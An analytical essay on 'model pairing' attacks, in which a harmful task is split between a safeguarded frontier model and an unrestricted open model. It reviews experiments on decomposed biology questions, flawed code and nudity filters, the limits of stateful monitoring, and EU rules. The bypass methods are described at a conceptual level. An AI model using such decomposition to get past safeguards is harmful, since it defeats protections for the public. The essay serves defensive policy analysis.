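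The objection is right about any particular task, but only after a delay. Suppose a frontier model becomes able to do the hard part of a task in January, and open models lag by four months. Until May, an attacker needs the frontier model for that part. After that, an open model can do the whole task, but by then the frontier model can do the hard parts of other tasks that no open model can. A shorter lag shortens the period in which pairing matters for each task, but pairing will matter for some tasks as long as there is a lag.

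The combination stops being more dangerous than either model once the unrestricted model can do the whole task alone. This isn't very reassuring, because the attacker then no longer has to split the task, and the safeguarded model's provider loses any chance it had to intervene.

The averages also understate the lag for attackers who can't run the best open models or get versions of them that don't refuse. The relevant lag is between the frontier and the best unrestricted model a given attacker can run.

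Brown and colleagues argue that a safeguarded model could provide uplift even if there were no lag. A provider may run the same model 100 times faster than an attacker with a single ordinary processor, which would allow much deeper searches in the same time. It may also connect the model to tools or private data that the attacker doesn't have. Two models of similar overall ability can also have different strengths. For example, one may know more while the other reasons more reliably over a long task.

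The argument from speed is plausible but limited, since an attacker can rent better hardware. Access to tools seems harder to replace. The experiments provide little evidence either way on whether combining models with different strengths adds danger, because they used pairs that also differed in their refusals. A better test would combine two models that both comply and check whether the pair outperforms each of them, since refusals couldn't explain that gain.

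Brown and colleagues also suggest that a weak unrestricted model can serve as a cheap stand-in for a novice. If so, the results would remain useful after open models caught up, because they would show roughly how much a frontier model helps a novice. But a language model is an imperfect substitute, because it can write 12 subquestions in seconds but can't visit a laboratory or ask a friend.

### Why success can rise while uplift falls

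An improvement in the open model has two effects on a pair. It raises the number of tasks that the pair completes, but also the number that the open model completes alone. Let $s$ be the success rate that the frontier model would have if it never refused, and let $g$ be the share of the gap between $w$ and $s$ that pairing closes. Then

$$p_{\text{pair}} = w + g(s-w), \qquad U = g(s-w).$$

If $w$ rises by 10 points while $s$ and $g$ stay the same, the uplift falls by $10g$ points and the pair's success rises by $10(1-g)$ points. The table uses made-up numbers, with $s$ at 90%. The weakest model closes little of the gap because it can't make much use of the answers.

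| Open model alone | Share of the gap closed | Pair | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 9% | 9 points |
| 10% | 50% | 50% | 40 points |
| 50% | 50% | 70% | 20 points |
| 80% | 50% | 85% | 5 points |

As the open model becomes more capable, the pair's success keeps rising, but the uplift from combining the models rises and then falls. It rises at first because the open model becomes able to use the frontier model's answers, and it falls later because the open model relies on them less.

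Brown and colleagues' results with GPT-5 mostly fit the later part of this pattern. From Llama 3.1 405B to Kimi K2 to Qwen2.5-72B, the pair's score rose while the uplift fell, although refusals by the first two models explain some of the trend. Qwen3-235B is an exception, because it scored highest alone but slightly lower with GPT-5 than Kimi K2 or Qwen2.5-72B did.

The uplifts with Gemini 2.5 are larger partly because they are measured against the open model alone. Gemini answered 64.7% of the questions correctly when asked directly, more than Llama or Kimi K2 did alone. Measured against Gemini's score, Llama's pair with Gemini gains about 16 points instead of 47, and Kimi's gains 18 instead of 33. The best jailbreak of Gemini scored 88.7%, slightly above all four pairs, so an attacker who could use it had no reason to combine models.

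### From good answers to real harm

These numbers all measure outputs, and how directly an output leads to harm varies by field. A fraudulent message can do damage as soon as someone believes it, while laboratory instructions do none until someone carries them out correctly.

Suppose that using a pair of models together raises a novice's chance of getting correct instructions from 30% to 60%, but a novice with correct instructions succeeds in the laboratory only 10% of the time. The novice's overall chance of success then rises from 3% to 6%. Both chances double, but the chance of getting correct instructions rises by 30 percentage points and the overall chance of success by only 3.

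*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial of how using language models affected novices' laboratory work in dual-use synthetic biology, which has both beneficial and harmful applications. Hong and colleagues describe the trial as the largest public one of its kind. They registered their plans in advance and had the results judged independently. The few earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work had at most ten participants or covered only short tasks.

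Hong and colleagues ran the trial because good benchmark scores don't show whether a novice would know how to get expert-level help from a model that could provide it, or could apply that help during a long and complicated task. Both could be harder with two models, since the novice would also have to divide the work and notice when the models disagree. But an unrestricted model might help by planning the work and writing the questions for the safeguarded one.

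The trial used models from mid-2025 and did not test pairs of models, so we can't tell from it which of these effects is larger or what a novice could do with the much more capable models available now.

A trial of model pairs could give harmless laboratory tasks to four groups of novices, all with access to the web. One group would have no model, one would have an unrestricted model, one would have a safeguarded model, and one would have both. The pair's uplift would be the difference in performance between the group with both models and the better of the two groups with one.

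At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, such a trial would need about 200 people per group, or about 800 in total, to detect a rise in success from 10% to 20%. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% would take almost 700 per group.

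## Who should test for combined use, and what providers can prevent

A developer can test its own model before releasing it, but the danger of combined use also depends on models that other people built. Researchers disagree about how much testing a single model can establish, who should do the remaining tests, and where to put defences when each answer from the safeguarded model is harmless on its own.

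### Testing a model or its surroundings

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, it makes no sense to ask whether a model by itself is safe from misuse. Whether an output does harm depends on how someone uses it, and the model usually lacks that information. A phishing email, for example, is an ordinary email with a link. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model never receives, so the model could reliably avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Similarly, someone spreading disinformation could ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context separately.

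Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse should be outside the model, at the places where attackers use its outputs. Pairing fits this argument well, because in the experiment on flawed code, Claude could not have known that another model would add the flaw. Narayanan and Kapoor still see some use for refusals, particularly for content that is harmful however it is used. They expect red teaming, in which testers imitate attackers, to be more useful as an early warning of new capabilities than as proof that a model is safe.

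Jones and colleagues see the problem similarly but give developers more to do. They want developers to test each model together with others and keep testing while it is in use, because every new release creates new combinations. They wouldn't withhold a model just because combining it with others gives attackers some help, since the same ability, such as explaining server logs, may also help developers find and fix bugs.

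Another approach is to measure marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technology already allow. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a framework they developed for this with Rishi Bommasani and others, which also accounts for existing defences. Using it, the group found that open models added little risk in automated detection of software vulnerabilities but substantial risk in the creation of intimate images without consent.

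These positions are easier to reconcile than they may seem, because the existing models include unrestricted ones. A careful estimate of marginal risk would therefore cover the new model's use in combination with them. Jones and colleagues point out that even a perfectly aligned model could have a large marginal risk. A tester would miss this risk by only asking the new model harmful questions and comparing its answers with those of older models, because a model that always refuses would appear to add nothing.

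### What a test of one model can establish

Narayanan and Kapoor say people believe safety is a property of models partly because that would be convenient. Companies could then determine whether a model was safe enough to release, and they would be liable only if its safety guarantees failed.

Requiring a company to stop its own model from giving harmful answers does have the real advantage of convenience, because the company controls those answers and an outsider can check them. A rule about combinations makes the company responsible for models it didn't build, used by people it may never identify.

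Testers can also learn a good deal about pairs by testing the strong model alone with its refusals switched off. In Brown and colleagues' tests, splitting a question worked less well than asking a willing strong model directly, so the strong model's success rate without refusals is a rough upper limit for the pair. If that rate is close to zero, adding a weaker model is unlikely to help much unless that model has some skill or information that the stronger one lacks.

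Developers need to test combined use mainly when a model would be dangerous without safeguards and they want to show that its safeguards reduce the risk enough. Suppose a frontier model completes 60% of a set of harmful tasks without refusals and none with them, but an attacker who combines the safeguarded model with an unrestricted one completes 30%. A developer who tested only the safeguarded model would conclude that the safeguards cut the completion rate by 60 percentage points, when the real reduction is only 30.

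This also makes the number of combinations more manageable. 10a Labs counted about 130 newly modified models a month, too many for a developer to retest its model with each one. But many are small, and a developer could keep a few good unrestricted partner models for testing and replace them as better ones appear. It should use more than one, because general ability didn't reliably predict which partner was most dangerous in Jones and colleagues' experiments.

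Writing hard tasks with reliable answers costs much more than running the models, as does a trial with hundreds of people. A single run with four open partners, 50 questions and six subquestions per question, as in one of the experiments by Brown and colleagues, takes 1,200 subquestions, which a frontier company could easily afford.

### Why developers may not want to look

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers have good reasons to search for this kind of misuse. If a developer finds that its model gives a dangerous answer, it can train the model to refuse and avoid bad press. But if it finds an effective attack made entirely of harmless answers, the developer may be unable to prevent it. It will then have to admit that it is knowingly selling a product that attackers can use, so it would be better off not finding the attack.

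They therefore want third parties to lead the testing, but warn that third parties can have their own biases. Until shortly before they wrote, much of the evidence on biological risks from language models had come from groups funded by a few effective altruism organisations.

Pairing strengthens the case for outside testers, because a public institute could run the same tasks with models from several competing companies. The institute would still need the companies' help to calculate the ceiling, which requires a version of each frontier model without refusals that normally only the developer has. Only the developer can change the safeguards if the results are bad.

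### Which release made the difference

Even a perfect test would not settle whose model caused the harm. Suppose, as in the opening example, that safeguarded model A alone completes 0 of 100 harmful tasks, unrestricted model B alone completes 5, and the pair completes 30. For simplicity, assume attackers could complete none of the tasks before either model was released.

| Order of release | Added by A | Added by B |
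|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0 | 30 |
| B, then A | 25 | 5 |
| Average of the two orders | 12.5 | 17.5 |

A's marginal risk is 0 points if it is released before B and 25 points if it is released after B, even though the models are the same in both cases. Each developer can call the other's release decisive, because A did no harm until someone released B, and B was nearly useless to attackers until someone released A.

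Considering what attackers would lose without each model doesn't settle the matter either. They would complete 25 fewer tasks without A and 30 fewer without B. Those losses add up to 55, although the pair completes only 30 tasks, because the 25 tasks that require both models are counted twice.

Averaging over the possible orders avoids the double counting. The result, which game theorists call the Shapley value, gives each developer its model's solo successes and splits the 25 shared ones equally. However, the shares change when other companies release models. If a rival releases an exact equivalent of A, the average over all six orders is about 4 points for each safeguarded model and 22 for B. B's share rises by more than 4 points although B and the total harm are unchanged.

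Substitutes create a more practical problem, as the results of Jones and colleagues on flawed code show. The best combination they tested, Mistral 7B with Claude 3 Opus, succeeded 49.7% of the time. Withdrawing Opus would have lowered the attacker's best success rate by about 8 points, to the 42.0% that Mistral reached with Claude 3 Haiku. Withdrawing only Haiku or only Sonnet wouldn't have lowered it at all. Withdrawing all three Claude models would have lowered it by about 24 points, to the 25.3% that Mixtral reached alone.

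Anthropic makes all three models and could have acted on them together. If each had come from a different company, two of the companies could truthfully have said that withdrawing their own model would achieve nothing. Marginal risk is a good guide to the effect of one company's decision, but it is a poor way to judge what an industry-wide rule could change.

Small increases can also add up unnoticed. If companies accept any release that helps attackers complete fewer than 5 more tasks out of 100, ten releases that each add 3 will all pass, and attackers will end up completing 30 more. Comparing every release with what attackers could do on a fixed date would reveal the total, but a company might then be held responsible for increases that its competitors caused.

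A regulator that wants to prevent harm may not need to divide the blame. If B is an open-weight model, nobody can recall it, so only A's provider can still act, even if B was released last. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the principle of the least cost avoider, which puts the duty on whoever can prevent the harm with the least burden. Before B's release, that might have been B's developer. Afterwards, it will usually be A's provider or someone outside both companies. The burden has to include what honest users lose.

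Narayanan and Kapoor also propose that anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should have to monitor and report misuse. This requirement would cover companies that run open models for paying customers, but not people who run a copy at home. They think that developers have a moral duty to bear some of the cost of misuse because they profit from beneficial use, but that no legal tool exists to make them do so.

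### What the rules ask for

Europe's most detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to developers of the most advanced models and covers large-scale risks, including help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter went far beyond current industry practice.

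The chapter lists "interactions with other AI models and/or AI systems" as a possible source of risk. The chapter also suggests ways to gather information about a risk, such as market analyses "focused on capabilities of other models available on the market". Companies that sign the Code must use the information they gather when they design their evaluations.

These clauses give a regulator good grounds to ask a company about pairing. The company could answer with a written scenario and an estimate of the harm, but results from testing an actual pair of models would be much stronger evidence.

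Two reporting duties in the European Commission's Code also suit combined use. A company must compare the model's risk with safeguards in place to its risk when testers have drawn out its full capabilities. A figure that covers only direct requests would make the safeguards look more effective than they are, as in the example with the 60% ceiling. The company must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. One such condition could be the release of an open model above a stated level of ability, which would be a clear trigger for the retesting that Jones and colleagues want.

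Other parts of the Code work for single models but need care when models are combined. Under certain conditions, a company can treat a new model as similarly safe to an older one if it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks and raises no materially different risk scenario. But the older model may have been acceptable when the available unrestricted partners were weak. It loses its status as a safe reference under the Code if there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are no longer acceptable, but someone has to notice that the unrestricted partners have improved.

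The Code also exempts a model from its security commitment, which is meant to prevent theft, if anyone can download a more capable one. This is marginal-risk reasoning, since a thief would gain little from stealing the less capable model. The reasoning works if the downloadable model is better at everything that matters, but if the two have different strengths, stealing the less capable one could still help someone who already has the other.

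According to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying rules took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. Under those powers, the Commission can request access to a model, so it could in principle arrange its own test of a pair of models.

Companies also have their own frameworks. In 2024, Jones and colleagues described the policies of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as ways to assess the misuse potential of individual models. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on three areas of frontier capability, one of which is biology and chemistry. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the Code and a Californian law on frontier AI, and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation.

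Organising the work by capability makes sense for deciding whether a model is dangerous without its safeguards. If it is, the developer also needs to know how much of the dangerous capability an attacker can still get from answers the safeguards allow.

### Monitoring a user's requests together

Providers may be able to recognise an attack from several requests even when each one looks harmless. Brown and colleagues tested this approach, called stateful monitoring, on the split questions from their biology benchmark. Their monitor scores each request for harmfulness, keeps up to 30 of a user's most suspicious requests, and has a language model judge them together. If the model labels the user harmful, the provider refuses all further requests from that user.

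Brown and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. When Llama 3 70B was the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 when it judged requests separately to 0.86 when it judged a user's requests together. A smaller model that they had trained to recognise these attacks improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. Judging requests together apparently helps most when the judge is good at reasoning about a long list of them.

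An AUC of 0.86 would be less useful in practice than it sounds. The table shows what the figures for Llama 3 70B would mean, assuming for illustration that the scores of harmful and harmless cases follow bell curves of equal width. A case is one request in the first row and one user in the second.

| What the monitor judges | AUC | Harmful cases caught if it flags 1% of harmless ones | Harmless cases flagged if it catches 90% of harmful ones |
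|---|---|---|---|
| Separate requests | 0.71 | 6% | 69% |
| A user's requests together | 0.86 | 21% | 40% |

At the stricter setting, monitoring users catches over three times the share of harmful cases. But suppose a service has a million users and 100 of them are attackers. A monitor that flags 1% of legitimate users would catch 21 of the attackers and also flag about 10,000 legitimate users, so only about one flagged user in 480 would be an attacker. Refusing every flagged user further service, as the monitor in the experiment does, would be hard to justify.

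Brown and colleagues also report that when they set the monitor to catch 90% of the harmful users, only 13% to 19% of its flags were correct. Their table calls the remaining 81% to 87% the false-positive rate, which normally means the share of legitimate users who are flagged. Here it is the share of flags that were wrong, so it doesn't show how many legitimate users the monitor would inconvenience.

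The test is only a rough guide to a real service. Its harmless requests came from WMDP questions that the same weak model had split up, whereas real customers ask about a much wider range of subjects, which could make attackers easier to pick out. But a large service also has many biologists whose ordinary work looks suspicious, and probably a far smaller share of attackers than the experiment had.

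Providers would do better to use such a monitor to choose which accounts employees review. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that finding misuse afterwards is much easier than preventing it inside the model, because an analyst can examine hundreds of requests from one account and may also have evidence of an actual attack. The risk of suspension or prosecution might also deter some attackers. However, a review may come after the damage is done, and employees would read the private conversations of people who have done nothing wrong.

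Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that there was no reliable evidence of how well companies' monitoring worked, because the companies disclosed so little. Anthropic's later reports give much more detail about individual cases, but they cover attackers who were caught, so we can't use them to work out what share got away.

Pairing also limits what even a perfect reviewer could find, because the openly harmful requests go to the other model. The flawed-code attack sent Claude only one ordinary request, so there was no pattern to detect. The attacks on biology questions used up to 12 requests per question, while training an open model on harmless answers takes thousands of requests. Monitoring is therefore more promising against people who collect answers in bulk than against people who need only one good answer.

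### Identity checks

A provider can judge requests together only if it knows they come from the same person. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that monitoring offers limited protection when a provider can't link accounts to a person.

Brown and colleagues suggest that providers might use stronger identity or payment checks, and point to the laws that require banks to verify their customers. Such checks would also make bans more effective. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the biology research platform, the operator returned within days.

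Checking users' identities, as banks do, would also burden legitimate users. Some people have no accepted documents, and others have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a journalist with a confidential source or a patient with an embarrassing question. The provider would have to store records linking people's names to their questions, which would be valuable to thieves and governments. Banks impose similar burdens on everyone to catch a small number of criminals, but people usually tell a chatbot more than they tell their bank.

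An identity check doesn't reveal a second model either. It mainly helps to defend against attacks that need many requests, and to find the attacker afterward.

### Vetted access to sensitive capabilities

Providers can also restrict certain kinds of help to users they have vetted. The European Commission's Code lists this as an example safeguard, and *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* suggests vetting for access to scientific capabilities.

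Vetting could ease the conflict that Glukhov and colleagues described, in which honest and harmful users need the same facts. A provider that treats all users alike has to give those facts to everyone or to nobody, but one that vets users can give full answers to a verified laboratory and general answers to an unknown user.

Deciding how much to restrict is the hard part. In the chemistry experiment, withholding harmless answers in only the closest field would have reduced the attacker's gain by about 5 points, because the next-closest field was almost as useful. Restricting both would have halved the gain, leaving biology as the most useful of the other fields tested. But it would have put a large part of ordinary chemistry behind an approval process.

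That burden would fall mostly on people without an institution to vouch for them, such as students, independent researchers, small companies and scientists in poorer countries. Large universities and drug companies could handle the paperwork. If approval were slow, some honest users would turn to other models, as happened on the biology platform. An overly broad restriction could therefore encourage people to build tools that combine models.

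Vetting also can't guarantee that an approved account won't be misused. A dishonest employee could pass answers on, or an intruder could take over the account. Vetting, combined with monitoring of approved accounts, seems most worthwhile for a narrow set of capabilities that could cause severe harm and that few people need. It is a poor remedy for flawed code, because the safeguarded model contributes ordinary programming help that millions of people use every day.

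### Tests before releasing an open model

Developers of open models have to test before release, because they can't tighten access afterward. A test for combined use would extend the tests that Wallace and colleagues ran on gpt-oss by adding a safeguarded frontier model, first as a partner during the task and then as a source of harmless training answers.

*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* recommends that developers of open models allow for progress in frontier models, because later frontier models will provide better answers for fine-tuning. This allowance might need to be large. In that study, a developer who tested Llama by fine-tuning it only on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have found little more than half the gain that Claude 4 Opus later made possible.

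The developer's forecast of progress only needs to cover the time until other open models are clearly better. After that, attackers have little reason to use the developer's model, and its marginal risk falls. This may take only months for a leading model, but it could take longer for a small model that is the best one able to run on an ordinary laptop.

Such tests would also need cooperation between competitors. An open developer would have to collect a frontier model's answers and train on them, which the frontier company may see as an attempt to copy its product. A public institute could run the test for both sides, or the frontier company could permit a limited trial. Small open developers would probably also need help paying for the tests.

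If a test shows a large gain, the open developer can delay the release, leave out some of the training data, or offer the model only through a service it controls. Each choice disadvantages researchers and companies that rely on open weights to run and modify models privately. Each also achieves little if another developer releases an equally capable model a month later. This substitution problem is a reason for open developers to agree on a common test instead of each setting its own.

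### Defences that don't depend on the model

The defences that Narayanan and Kapoor prefer have an advantage against pairs of models because they work the same way however many models the attacker used. An email scanner can block a phishing message, and the maintainers of an open-source project can review and test a contribution before accepting it, regardless of who or what wrote the text.

Defences of this kind are much better for some harms than for others. Email providers have had a couple of decades to improve their scanners. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an attacker still has to obtain materials, grow cells in a laboratory without killing them, and spread the result, so controls at those stages could stop someone who already has correct instructions. But a model might also help with each stage, and a single failure could be catastrophic, so it would be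 unwise to give up on model safeguards against biological weapons because they are incomplete.

For explicit images of real people, the harm can begin as soon as someone shares the picture, and removing it later may not undo the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a provider may reasonably refuse to generate any nudity, since this hinders honest users much less than refusing to write emails would. But combining the two models in the image experiment bypassed that safeguard, because DALL-E 3 only had to draw people with their clothes on.

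Defences outside the model also shift the burden from AI companies to everyone else. Maintainers have to review more code, and people have to stop treating a realistic video as proof that something happened. Companies that sell access to frontier models could help with some of this, for instance by giving maintainers free use of their best models to check contributions for flaws. Unlike a refusal, that help would also protect against code written entirely by an unrestricted model.
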